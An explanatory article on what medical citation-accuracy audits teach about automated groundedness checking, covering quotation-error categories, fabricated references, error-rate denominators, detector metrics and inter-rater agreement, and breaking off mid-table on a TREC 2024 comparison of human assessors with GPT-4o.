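# What citation accuracy studies teach about automated groundedness checking

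## The shared question: does the source support the claim?

Citation accuracy studies are audits of published papers. A researcher picks a citation, finds the work it points to, and judges whether that work supports the sentence that cites it. De Lacey and colleagues published an early study of major medical journals in 1985, and dozens more have followed in medicine alone. Automated groundedness checking is much newer. It developed around language models, AI systems that write text, because their output often contains statements with no basis in the documents supplied to them. A detector is a model that takes a claim and a source text and returns a verdict or score on whether the text supports the claim.

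In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. Later authors cited the letter more than 600 times. One of them wrote, in a passage quoted by CBS News, "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction." That sentence is the citing claim, the statement that the citation should support, and the letter is the cited source.

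An auditor who checks the letter against the claim as stated would find that it doesn't support it, because the letter reports four cases of addiction and the claim allows none. The letter also covers only people who received the drugs in hospital, and Jick said in 2017 that it had no bearing on long-term use by outpatients. Another citing author wrote, more cautiously, that "addiction rarely evolves in the setting of painful conditions". This claim is harder to judge, because "rarely" agrees with the letter but "painful conditions" covers far more than hospital patients. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) describes a template that the sales force of Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, could use to answer doctors' worries about addiction. The template cited the 1980 letter and misstated how long the patients had taken opioids.

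A detector receives the same two texts. *FaithLens* (2025) tests general language models as detectors with a prompt that contains a document and a statement and asks whether the document supports the statement. The document need not support the statement explicitly, but it must strongly imply it. A general language model used this way is an LLM judge. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats checking citations and checking claims as two instances of one task, and the wording of the two questions supports this view. In practice, the checkers differ in how much of the source they read. An auditor can read the whole article, while a detector often receives only an evidence passage, the part of the cited source against which it judges the claim. This difference hardly matters for a five-sentence letter, but it can decide the verdict for a long trial report.

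### Quotation errors, bibliographic errors and fabricated references

A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the citing claim as stated. The term covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 audits and found that 16.9% of quotations were incorrect.

Audits usually grade these errors as major or minor. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all, or contradicts it. De Lacey and colleagues found the claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, cited to sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, the claim differs from the source but keeps its main point, as when an author wrote of "42 patients" but the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Even a CBS News report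 on the misuse of the 1980 letter made a minor error when it said that nearly 40,000 patients were given the drugs. Porter and Jick examined the records of that many patients, but fewer than 12,000 of them had received a narcotic.

Bibliographic errors, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong year or page, concern the reference and not the claim. They can make the paper harder to find, but the paper can still support the claim. The terms are easy to confuse. Baethge and Jergas follow a convention in which "citation accuracy" refers to names, dates and pages, and "quotation accuracy" to content, as do Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*. Liu and colleagues, however, use "citation verification" for checking content.

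Language models readily produce fabricated references, which point to works that do not exist, and two large audits have tried to count them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate from before language models became widespread. They estimate that four collections of papers contained 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025. A Columbia University team used a stricter method, classifying references one by one. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in papers from January 2023 to February 2026.

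Both teams searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess of 8,140 references there in August 2025 alone, about twice what the Columbia team found in three years. Their methods probably account for much of the gap. The Columbia system looked up each reference's identifier and then filtered out doubtful cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess and did not judge individual references. Even by their higher estimate, fabricated references made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a small fraction of the rate at which auditors find quotation errors.

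Fabricated citations and bibliographic errors can overlap. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with corrupted details. It cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The analyst classed 66 of them as total fabrications, but all 100 had several incorrect fields.

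A database lookup can expose fabricated references and most bibliographic errors, but not quotation errors. As *SemanticCite* (2025) points out, a reference may be correct in every detail while the citing author mischaracterises the findings. The lookup still has to come first, because an incorrect identifier can put the wrong paper into the detector and make a supported claim look unsupported.

### Groundedness

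A text is grounded in a source when the source supports everything the text states, so a summary with nineteen supported sentences and one invented one is not grounded. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google groups, applies this strict standard. A language model answers a request using a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer counts as accurate only if the document fully supports it. Other language models judge the answers. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the prompts but changes the judges, so a difference between scores from the two versions may come from the change of judges rather than the model being tested.

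*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers an everyday test of whether a source supports a claim. A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* offered in its support if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows for arithmetic and ordinary background knowledge. In one example, a short biography of George Harrison gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. A listener can affirm that, according to the biography, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although his age isn't given.

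To check a claim against its source, a reader must be able to interpret the claim. "He was 25 years old" can't be interpreted without knowing who "he" is and what date is meant. Claims that cite a source often have the same problem. The sentence about the 1980 letter refers to "this pain population", and a checker who receives only that sentence has to guess which population it means.

The test also doesn't measure whether a claim is true. A claim can be grounded in a source that is wrong, and a true claim can be ungrounded because its author cited the wrong paper. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Citation audits have the same limit. Baethge and Jergas note that a quotation can be correct even when the study it comes from is invalid.

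### Natural language inference

Many detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In a citation check, the premise is the evidence passage and the hypothesis is the citing claim. For example, the premise might be the invented sentence "The series comprised 42 abscesses in 40 patients."

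| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least one patient had more than one abscess. | Entailment | If the premise is true, this must be true as well. |
| Most of the patients recovered within a month. | Neutral | The premise contains nothing about recovery. |
| The series comprised 42 patients. | Contradiction | The premise and this sentence cannot both be true. |

Research on claim verification uses much the same categories under different names. Sarol and colleagues list them as support, refute and not enough information, and note that researchers often treat the task as NLI. Other work uses only two categories. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies a statement as either attributable to a document or not, and counts contradictions as "not attributable".

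None of these labels measures how serious an error is. The claim about 42 patients reproduces the minor error from De Lacey's audit, but under NLI it is a contradiction. The claim about Korsakoff's syndrome was a major error, but under NLI it is neutral when the source never mentions the syndrome.

### Scoring a checker

Researchers score a detector by comparing its verdicts with those of human readers. The counts below are invented and assume that 170 of 1,000 citations are wrong, which is close to the rate in the medical audits.

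| | Citation is wrong | Citation is correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector flags it | 102 | 83 | 185 |
| Detector passes it | 68 | 747 | 815 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong citations that the detector flags, here 102 / 170, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of correct citations that it passes, here 747 / 830, or 0.90. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 102 / 185, or 0.55. An editor who follows up every flag will find a real error a little more than half the time.

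F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. Doing that would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.17, for an F1 of 0.29.

The scores so far are for finding wrong citations. With the same counts, F1 for the correct citations is 0.91. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 0.74, so the 170 wrong citations count as much as the 830 correct ones.

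Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, gives no such protection. The detector in the table gets 849 of 1,000 right, or 85%. A checker that passes every citation gets 830 right, or 83%, because 83% of the citations happen to be correct. Their accuracy differs by only two percentage points, even though the detector finds 60% of the errors and the other checker finds none. The other measures make this failure clear. The checker that passes everything has a recall of 0, an F1 on wrong citations of 0, and a macro F1 of 0.45. Its precision is undefined because it raises no flags.

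An F1 score can mislead in the same way when it is reported without the class it was calculated for. If correct citations are the positive class, the checker that passes every citation has an F1 of 0.91.

### Natural errors and built benchmarks

The audits that Baethge and Jergas pooled, published between 1984 and 2022, cover 32,074 quotations. The errors in them arose in ordinary scholarly work, through haste, misreading or a botched revision. Developers of detectors seldom have material like this. Sarol and colleagues found that most audit datasets were small, confined to specialised fields and not public. Liu and colleagues considered natural errors too costly to gather in quantity, so researchers made wrong citations for their 1,453-item dataset by distorting correct ones. The team found a published example of every specific type of error they define. Still, testing with planted errors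 shows whether a detector can catch the kinds of mistakes the dataset's designers thought of, which may not be the kinds that authors make.

Benchmarks also differ from published papers in their proportion of supported to unsupported claims. Seo and colleagues drew on 14 benchmarks and balanced the labels one to one, which is sensible for comparing models. If the hypothetical detector above kept its recall and specificity on 500 wrong and 500 correct citations, it would raise 300 true flags and 50 false ones, and its precision would be 0.86 instead of 0.55.

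Auditors can also benefit from automated checking. The median audit in the review by Baethge and Jergas covered 235 citations, only seven studies reported how well their raters agreed, and no universal definition of a major or minor error exists. A detector can read far more than a pair of raters can, and anyone who tests one has to set the labels in advance. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have already turned 222 citations from a hand audit of prominent journals into a dataset for detectors. To reduce the auditors' four grades to three labels, they gave citations that the source partly substantiated the same label as those it contradicted.

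## Checking citations by hand: procedure, error categories and error rates

Auditors count references, which are entries in a paper's reference list, and quotations, which are the places in the text where the author cites those entries. One reference can have many quotations. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, mentions an extreme case with 13. Each quotation is attached to its own claim, so auditors have to judge quotations rather than references, but most have drawn their samples from reference lists.

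### Drawing the sample

Auditors usually choose the journals first. Mogull analysed 15 audits meant to represent medicine or one of its specialties. The researchers drew the journals at random in only one of these audits. In the other 14, they picked journals they thought were representative.

The choice of journals can change the measured error rate considerably. Mogull recalculated the error rates from two audits of orthopaedic journals as 34.2% for the 2007–8 sample and 17.9% for the 2009 sample. Two journals appeared in both samples, with similar rates each time. The American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* had rates of 22.8% and 20.0%, and the British edition 15.8% and 16.2%. Mogull suggests that the gap between the two audits came from the journals they did not share.

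Most auditors pick random entries from the journals' reference lists, but De Lacey and colleagues picked random quotations from the text. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, examined 250 random citations, 50 from each of five prominent journals, including *Science* and *Nature*.

Other researchers start from a cited source and check the papers that cite it. Sarol and colleagues chose 100 highly cited biomedical articles on a range of diseases, all with freely available full text, and sampled 3,063 citations to them. They favoured papers that cited the same source more than once, because they took repeated citation as a sign that the source mattered to the paper. Starting from the source saves reading, since an annotator who has studied one source can judge dozens of citations to it. But this sample can't give an error rate for the literature as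 a whole, because most papers are not highly cited.

Some audits check only the citations to a single paper. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, Glenton and Carlsen looked for articles that cited their own earlier descriptive article as a recommendation. They found this misreading in 50.7% of 205 citing articles. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) excludes single-paper audits from its pooled rates, since researchers may have picked the paper because they had noticed people misquoting it.

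### From the citation marker to a verdict

For each citation, auditors must decide which words the marker covers. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, describe a sentence that mentions Greenland, Svalbard and South China but cites one source for the South China data only. An auditor who takes the whole sentence as the citing claim will find it only partly supported, although the author has made no mistake. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models Zhang and Abernethy tested, gave this verdict.

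Sarol's annotators saw the full paragraph with the citation marker highlighted. They could select several sentences as the citing claim, or only part of one. They usually selected just the sentence with the marker, and the corpus has 3,420 citing sentences for its 3,063 citations. Selection is sometimes impossible because a reader may be unable to tell what each of the four sources contributes to a compound statement that ends with "[2–5]".

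The annotators then searched the full text of each source for evidence and could mark up to five passages, each a sentence, a paragraph or a whole section. Sarol and colleagues left out citations whose evidence was in a table, a figure or a supplementary file, although they describe such citations as fairly common. Their corpus therefore probably contains fewer claims about specific numbers than an ordinary sample would.

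Searching the cited source for support takes most of the time. Smith and Cumberledge spent two months checking citations, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020). Authors seldom gave page numbers, and one citation led to an old edition of a 1,000-page medical textbook, where the two researchers eventually found support for the claim.

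Auditors who have the claim and the evidence side by side still have to decide how literally to read the claim. Jergas and Baethge give an example from an audit of their own, in which an author writes that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites several papers. On a strict reading, only a source reporting that the debate has gone on for a long time would support the sentence. The auditors accepted papers that contributed to the debate. From the examples in other audits, Jergas and Baethge conclude that most auditors read this generously. A stricter reader would find more errors in the same papers.

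If more than one person rated the citations, the last step is to reconcile their judgments. At least two people judged the quotations independently in only 15 of the 28 audits that Jergas and Baethge reviewed. Experts who disagree usually discuss the case until they reach a consensus. Wakeling and colleagues describe a large biomedical audit by Pavlovic and colleagues that went further. Three team members reviewed each doubtful citation and then consulted the first author of the cited paper.

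Sarol and colleagues used five annotators, all students in the life sciences, and worked in three phases:

1. All five labelled citations to the same ten sources. The whole group reconciled one source together, and pairs reconciled the other nine.
2. Pairs of annotators labelled citations to 20 more sources independently and then reconciled their labels.
3. Each annotator worked alone on 14 sources, and a colleague then reviewed and corrected the labels.

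One annotator made a final pass over everything, so for 70 of the 100 sources the second reader saw the first reader's label before forming a view. This makes it easier to let a doubtful label stand, which matters to anyone using the labels as an answer key because agreement in the first two phases was only fair.

### Major and minor errors

De Lacey and colleagues defined a serious error as a quotation "seriously misrepresenting or bearing no resemblance to the original source". Their lesser grade covered quotations that could mislead a reader but did not destroy or fundamentally alter the source's meaning, such as the "42 patients" error.

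Later auditors divided major errors into three kinds, and Mogull gives a published example of each:

- **The source fails to substantiate the claim.** Anatomists wrote that most of the heart muscles they studied were conical or flat-topped "according to Victor's classification" for the left ventricle. The paper by Victor and Nayak contains no such classification and deals with the right ventricle.
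- **The source is unrelated to the claim.** An author cited an article by Lowe for the statement that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer. Lowe's article is about treatment and never discusses causes.
- **The source contradicts the claim.** An author wrote that the blood levels in a group of people were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The source was a study of lead poisoning in rats, in which kidney failure persisted after blood lead had returned to normal.

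Minor errors include small numerical slips, oversimplifications and generalisations. One author wrote that researchers had found no association between retinol in the blood and later cancer, but the source had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull lists this error as minor. A reader interested in lung cancer might reasonably disagree, because the source did not study it, so the grade depends on what the auditor thinks the sentence's main point is.

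### Full, partial and no substantiation

Smith and Cumberledge sorted citations by how far the source substantiated the claim, and Zhang and Abernethy wrote definitions that follow this scheme. A claim is fully substantiated if the source supports all of the relevant part. It is partially substantiated if it contains a minor error that does not invalidate its purpose. It is unsubstantiated if the source supports no part of it, whether because the source contradicts it, concerns something else or lacks the information.

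These definitions don't cover some partly supported claims. Suppose an author writes that a drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes, but the source supports only the claim about blood pressure. The claim about strokes is too important for its lack of support to be a minor error, but the source does support part of the sentence, so neither of the lower grades fits. Auditors need a rule for such cases, and those with different rules will report different shares of major errors.

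Smith and Cumberledge also had a category for claims that no outside source could substantiate. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education about papers whose methods section was a single sentence saying the authors had used another paper's methods. A checker can read the other paper, but that paper contains no evidence of what the citing authors did.

They judged 8.5% of citations unsubstantiated, 3.6% partially substantiated and 12.9% impossible to substantiate, for a total of 25%. The last category makes up about half of that total, and the rate is 12.1% if only misreported sources count. The 25% figure is therefore a poor comparison for medical audits that have no "impossible to substantiate" category.

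### The seven error types of the Sarol corpus

Sarol and colleagues wanted labels that described an error more precisely than "major" or "minor". They took six error types from earlier audits and added one of their own, ETIQUETTE, for citations whose purpose is unclear. The table lists the types in order of priority. An annotator who saw two types of error in one citation recorded only the one with higher priority.

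| Error type | Grade | What the annotator found | Citations | Share of all 3,063 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| CONTRADICT | Major | The claim contradicts a statement in the source. | 92 | 3.0% |
| NOT_SUBSTANTIATE | Major | The source is relevant but fails to substantiate everything in the claim. | 243 | 7.9% |
| IRRELEVANT | Major | The source contains nothing relevant to the claim. | 217 | 7.1% |
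| OVERSIMPLIFY | Minor | The claim oversimplifies or overgeneralises the findings. | 111 | 3.6% |
| MISQUOTE | Minor | The claim misstates a number or percentage. | 38 | 1.2% |
| INDIRECT | Minor | The evidence passage itself cites another work for the claim. | 82 | 2.7% |
| ETIQUETTE | Minor | It is unclear what the author is citing from the source. | 417 | 13.6% |

The annotators judged the other 1,863 citations (60.8%) accurate. The error rate of 39.2% is far above the usual range in medicine, and a large part of the difference comes from the new error type, ETIQUETTE, which accounts for more than a third of all the errors. ETIQUETTE errors concern how the author placed the citation, and the source may well support the claim. The error rate falls to 25.6% without them, and to 22.9% if indirect citations are also excluded.

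Because of the priority rule, an indirect citation that also fails to substantiate its claim appears only under NOT_SUBSTANTIATE, so the count of 82 INDIRECT citations is a minimum. The count of misquoted numbers is also a minimum, because it leaves out those in claims with a more serious error.

Partial support is harder to classify. The definition of NOT_SUBSTANTIATE, a major error, can cover a claim when the source supports one half of it but not the other. Auditors who grade substantiation as full, partial or none are more likely to grade such a claim as partial. Sarol and colleagues acknowledge that OVERSIMPLIFY and NOT_SUBSTANTIATE differ mainly in severity and that the line between them is partly subjective.

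Pavlovic and colleagues also studied citations to highly cited biomedical papers. They examined 7,438 citations to 27 papers by members of their own team and found errors in 9.2%, although their scheme also counted findings that came from another source. The two studies used different sources, so their error rates can't be compared directly. The judges in the other study were students working across many fields, while those in the Pavlovic study had help from the people who wrote the cited papers. This difference probably affected the verdicts.

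### Error rates in medicine

Baethge and Jergas produced the best overall estimate for medicine by pooling 46 audits. They searched for audits in any language, included dissertations and conference abstracts, and used each audit's own definition of an error.

| Kind of error | Audits | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
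| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |
| Indirect citations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% |

The lower three rates add up to more than the total because each comes from a different set of audits and some auditors count indirect citations as minor errors.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the audits estimate the average error rate, but it is little help in predicting the result of the next audit. For that, Baethge and Jergas give a prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which the error rate from a further audit would probably fall. An audit that found errors in 10% or 30% of a journal's citations would therefore not be unusual.

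The review found few useful predictors of which papers will have errors. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often their papers are cited, had slightly lower error rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Surgical and non-surgical fields had similar rates of major errors, but minor errors were more common in non-surgical fields (13.0% against 5.0%). This difference may be due as much to stricter auditors as to less careful authors.

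Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over the four decades of quotations. They plotted each audit's error rate, in log odds, against the year of the quotations and found a slope of −0.002 per year, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. This is good evidence against a dramatic change, but it doesn't show that the rate stayed constant. At the lower end of the interval, the odds of an error would have fallen by about two thirds between 1984 and 2022, and at the upper end they would have doubled.

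Few of the errors seem trivial for the papers that contain them. In an audit of citations to psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible.

### References or quotations as the denominator

Many of the published rates are not comparable, because auditors divided their errors by different totals. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 references and cites them in 166 places, and 24 of these quotations are wrong. That is 24 errors per 100 references, but an error rate of 14.5% per quotation. The first figure looks like a percentage, but it is the number of wrong quotations divided by the number of references, so it would be 166% if every quotation were wrong.

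Mogull found that most medical audits reported this mixed figure. The 15 audits in the analysis found 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 0.241 errors per reference. Only a few of the auditors recorded how many quotations they examined, so Mogull estimated the missing totals from four audits that reported both numbers. Those four covered 1,470 quotations for 888 references, or 1.66 quotations per reference. At that rate, the 15 audits covered about 5,535 quotations, which lowers the error rate to 14.5%.

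Mogull also excluded indirect citations from the error rate where the data allowed, because the information in them may be correct. Seven audits reported indirect citations in enough detail for a separate estimate of 10.4%. Excluding them helps explain why major errors make up 64.8% of the errors in Mogull's analysis but only about half in the review by Baethge and Jergas.

The choice of denominator also explains almost all of an apparent improvement between two reviews by Jergas and Baethge. They reported a total error rate of 25.4% in 2015 and 16.9% ten years later. In the first review they used the rates as the auditors had published them, mostly with references as the denominator. In the second they used quotations as the denominator, and where an audit had not reported the number of quotations, they estimated it using an average of 1.56 per reference. When they applied the new method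 to the 28 audits of the first review, the old rate became 17.0%.

The correction may go too far. It suits an audit in which the researchers read every quotation of each reference and counted every error, but many audits were done differently. In one of ten audits in Mogull's analysis that reported errors per reference, the researchers recorded only the first quotation of each reference. They therefore judged as many quotations as references, and a larger denominator makes their error rate too low. In four others, the researchers kept only the most serious error for each reference. Mogull expects this to push the estimate slightly upwards, but once the denominator covers all the quotations, any other errors they left out make the rate too low.

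The pooled data fit this suspicion. The 22 audits for which Baethge and Jergas estimated the denominator had an error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 roughly undoes the correction and gives 19.8%, close to the rate in the other group. A denominator that is too large is at least as plausible an explanation for the gap as the 22 audits having covered more accurate papers. Baethge and Jergas describe their method as conservative and think 16.9% is more likely too low than too high. They advise future auditors to check every quotation of a reference, or at least to report how many they checked.

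### Authors judging citations of their own work

Wakeling and colleagues avoided the denominator problem by showing each participant one citation. They also asked the cited article's corresponding author to assess the citation rather than assessing it themselves.

Their scripts collected 765,380 citations from open-access articles published between 2018 and 2020, each with the surrounding paragraph. The researchers removed self-citations and paragraphs that were very long or very short, and chose one citation at random from each section of an article. In mid-2022 they sent 127,928 invitations and received 2,648 replies. Each respondent saw a real citation of their own article and answered several questions about it, including these two:

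| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| How far does your article support the statement? | Fully supports | 62.4% |
| | Partially supports | 29.5% |
| | Unrelated | 6.5% |
| | Contradicts | 1.6% |
| Do you consider this an appropriate citation? | Agree or strongly agree | 71.1% |
| | Neutral | 12.2% |
| | Disagree or strongly disagree | 16.6% |

Wakeling and colleagues take the 16.6% who disagreed as their error rate, but by the first question, 37.6% of the citations lacked full support. The figures differ because support depends only on the statement and the source, while appropriateness also depends on the citation's purpose. Nearly half of the respondents thought the citing author had used their article for background. A loose summary can be enough to direct readers to earlier work on a topic, and the writer of that work may be content with it.

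Some respondents judged support and appropriateness differently. Only 8.1% called their article unrelated or contradictory to the statement. Even if all of them also judged the citation inappropriate, about half of the "inappropriate" ratings must have come from respondents who saw at least partial support. Less than 29% of respondents, including the neutral ones, did not call the citation appropriate, so at least 8% of all respondents must have approved of a citation even though their article did not fully support the statement.

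Respondents were similarly tolerant of oversimplification. Almost a quarter agreed that the citing article oversimplified their work, but 43.7% of these still considered the citation appropriate, and about half did not think it would mislead a reader. One commented, "There's obviously more nuance than their statement but it's good enough." Complaints of oversimplification were most common for background citations (27.2%) and least common where the citing article used the cited work's methods or data (15%).

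The survey rate of 16.6% is close to the 16.9% from the medical audits, but the match is weak evidence that either figure is right. If Wakeling and colleagues had used the question about support, their error rate would have been 8.1% or 37.6%, depending on whether they counted partial support as an error. Another reason for caution is that only about 2% of the invited authors replied, probably because many mail systems blocked the invitation or marked it as spam. Those who did reply may have had stronger views on citation than their colleagues. Cited authors also benefit from being cited, even wrongly, because citation counts are used to measure their success.

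The survey is more useful for comparing fields. Authors in the physical and environmental sciences judged 13.1% of citations inappropriate and authors in engineering 20.4%, with the other fields in between. The differences were not statistically significant. All respondents answered the same questions, so Wakeling and colleagues suggest that the much wider spread in rates among audits comes from differences in method rather than field.

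Authors know their own articles better than an auditor does, but they may not apply an auditor's standard. One respondent described a citation as accurate but going "slightly too far", because the article had reported a strong correlation and the citing authors had presented it as causation. An auditor could reasonably grade this as a minor error, because it overstates a real finding, or as a major one, because the source does not support a causal claim.

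## Measuring how far human checkers agree

Two auditors who judge the same citations will sometimes disagree, and anyone who tests a detector against their labels needs to know how often. If each auditor flags 17 of 100 citations as wrong, and 10 of those citations are flagged by both, they disagree on 14 of the 100.

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater A flags it | 10 | 7 | 17 |
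| Rater A passes it | 7 | 76 | 83 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The raters agree on 86% of the citations. This sounds good, but most citations are correct, so two people who flagged 17 citations each at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater kept the same flagging rate but picked citations at random. Both raters would then flag a citation with probability 0.17 × 0.17 and both would pass it with probability 0.83 × 0.83:

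p_e = 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718

κ = (0.86 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.50

The raters achieved half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. Of the 24 citations in the table that at least one rater flagged, both raters flagged only 10. On a scale proposed by Landis and Koch in 1977 and still used by many researchers, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

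Kappa also depends on how common wrong citations are. Suppose two raters each flag 90% of the wrong ones and pass 90% of the correct ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Share of citations that are wrong | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 17% | 82% | 64% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |

The raters are equally good in all three rows. Their kappa falls only because chance agreement rises as errors become rarer. The same raters would therefore get a higher kappa on a benchmark split evenly between supported and unsupported claims than on a sample of published citations.

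### Why kappa differs so much between studies

Baethge and Jergas found a kappa for seven of 46 medical audits. These kappas averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. If two raters sorted 100 citations only into right and wrong, and each marked 17 as wrong, a kappa of about 0.73 would mean that they had marked 13 of the same citations as wrong. Six of the seven audits cover surgical fields, mostly orthopaedics, and the seventh covers emergency medicine. Agreement may have been lower in the other 39 audits, since auditors have more reason to publish a kappa when it is high.

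Sarol and colleagues measured much lower agreement on their eight labels. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.18 in the first phase and 0.31 in the second. If the annotators used the labels in the same proportions as the finished corpus, they chose the same label for about 51% of citations in the first phase and 59% in the second.

Agreement in a newer dataset is close to the medical average. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 1,444 citations in information and library science. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.75.

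| Study | Raters | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Baethge and Jergas, seven audits | Varied | Varied | 0.73 (mean) |
| Sarol and colleagues, first phase | Five life science students | Eight | 0.18 |
| Sarol and colleagues, second phase | The same students, in pairs | Eight | 0.31 |
| He and colleagues | Three information scientists | Six | 0.748 |
| He and colleagues | The same | Three | 0.752 |
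| Liu and colleagues, 15 citations | Two language processing researchers | Nine error types | 0.763 |
| Liu and colleagues, 49 citations | The same | Nine error types | 0.634 |

More labels give raters more ways to differ, but the number of labels can't explain the whole gap. When He and colleagues merged their six labels into three, kappa barely changed, because merging removed disagreements between the merged labels but also raised chance agreement. The choice of labels may matter more. Sarol's students had to decide whether a citation's purpose was unclear, which the six labels in the newer study don't require.

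The raters' expertise probably contributed too. The information scientists read papers in their own field, whereas the students read about a wide range of diseases. Sarol and colleagues think that specialists in each topic might have agreed more, but hiring them wasn't feasible.

The students also had to find the evidence themselves. They agreed almost perfectly on which sentences formed the citing claim (0.96), but poorly on which sentences of the source were relevant to it (0.20 in the first phase and 0.37 in the second). Some of this disagreement is harmless, because an article may state the same finding in several places. But two annotators who judge a claim against different passages can easily reach different verdicts, even if they would have agreed when given the same passage. Other datasets that link citing sentences to sentences in the source have similar kappas, from 0.16 to 0.52.

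Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence passage, so raters didn't have to search for it. But their kappas cover only citations that someone had deliberately distorted. The raters had to name the error, and the kappas don't show how well raters could tell a wrong citation from a correct one. For the 49 citations, one rater had planted each error and the other tried to identify it. The kappa from 15 citations is also very imprecise, since one changed verdict would move it by about 0.08.

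Practice and clearer guidelines seem to improve agreement. After each of several pilot rounds, He and colleagues revised their guidelines to clarify borderline cases. Sarol's team also refined its guidelines as the work went on, and agreement improved. The second phase used different sources, though, so some of the improvement may have come from easier citations. The team calculated kappa on only the first 30 sources, so agreement on the other 70 is unknown.

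These studies differ in labels, expertise, evidence search and training all at once, so comparing them can't show how much each factor affects agreement. Baethge and Jergas also mention an audit suggesting that raters agree better on major errors than on minor ones, so severity may be another factor.

### Human assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Researchers who test detectors on text from language models also depend on human labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. In 2024 it included systems that retrieve web passages and write an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's human assessors with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 10,907 pairs of an answer sentence and the first passage it cited. The passages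 were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, so the assessors had little text to search.

The assessors and the model used the same three labels. "Full support" means the passage supports everything in the sentence, "partial support" means it supports some of it, and "no support" means it supports none of it. For 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 pairs from scratch. For another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it.

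The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs judged from scratch and 72% of those where the assessors saw the model's label. Given how often each side used each label, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57. The published percentages and label counts are enough to reconstruct the full comparison for the from-scratch pairs:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
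|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
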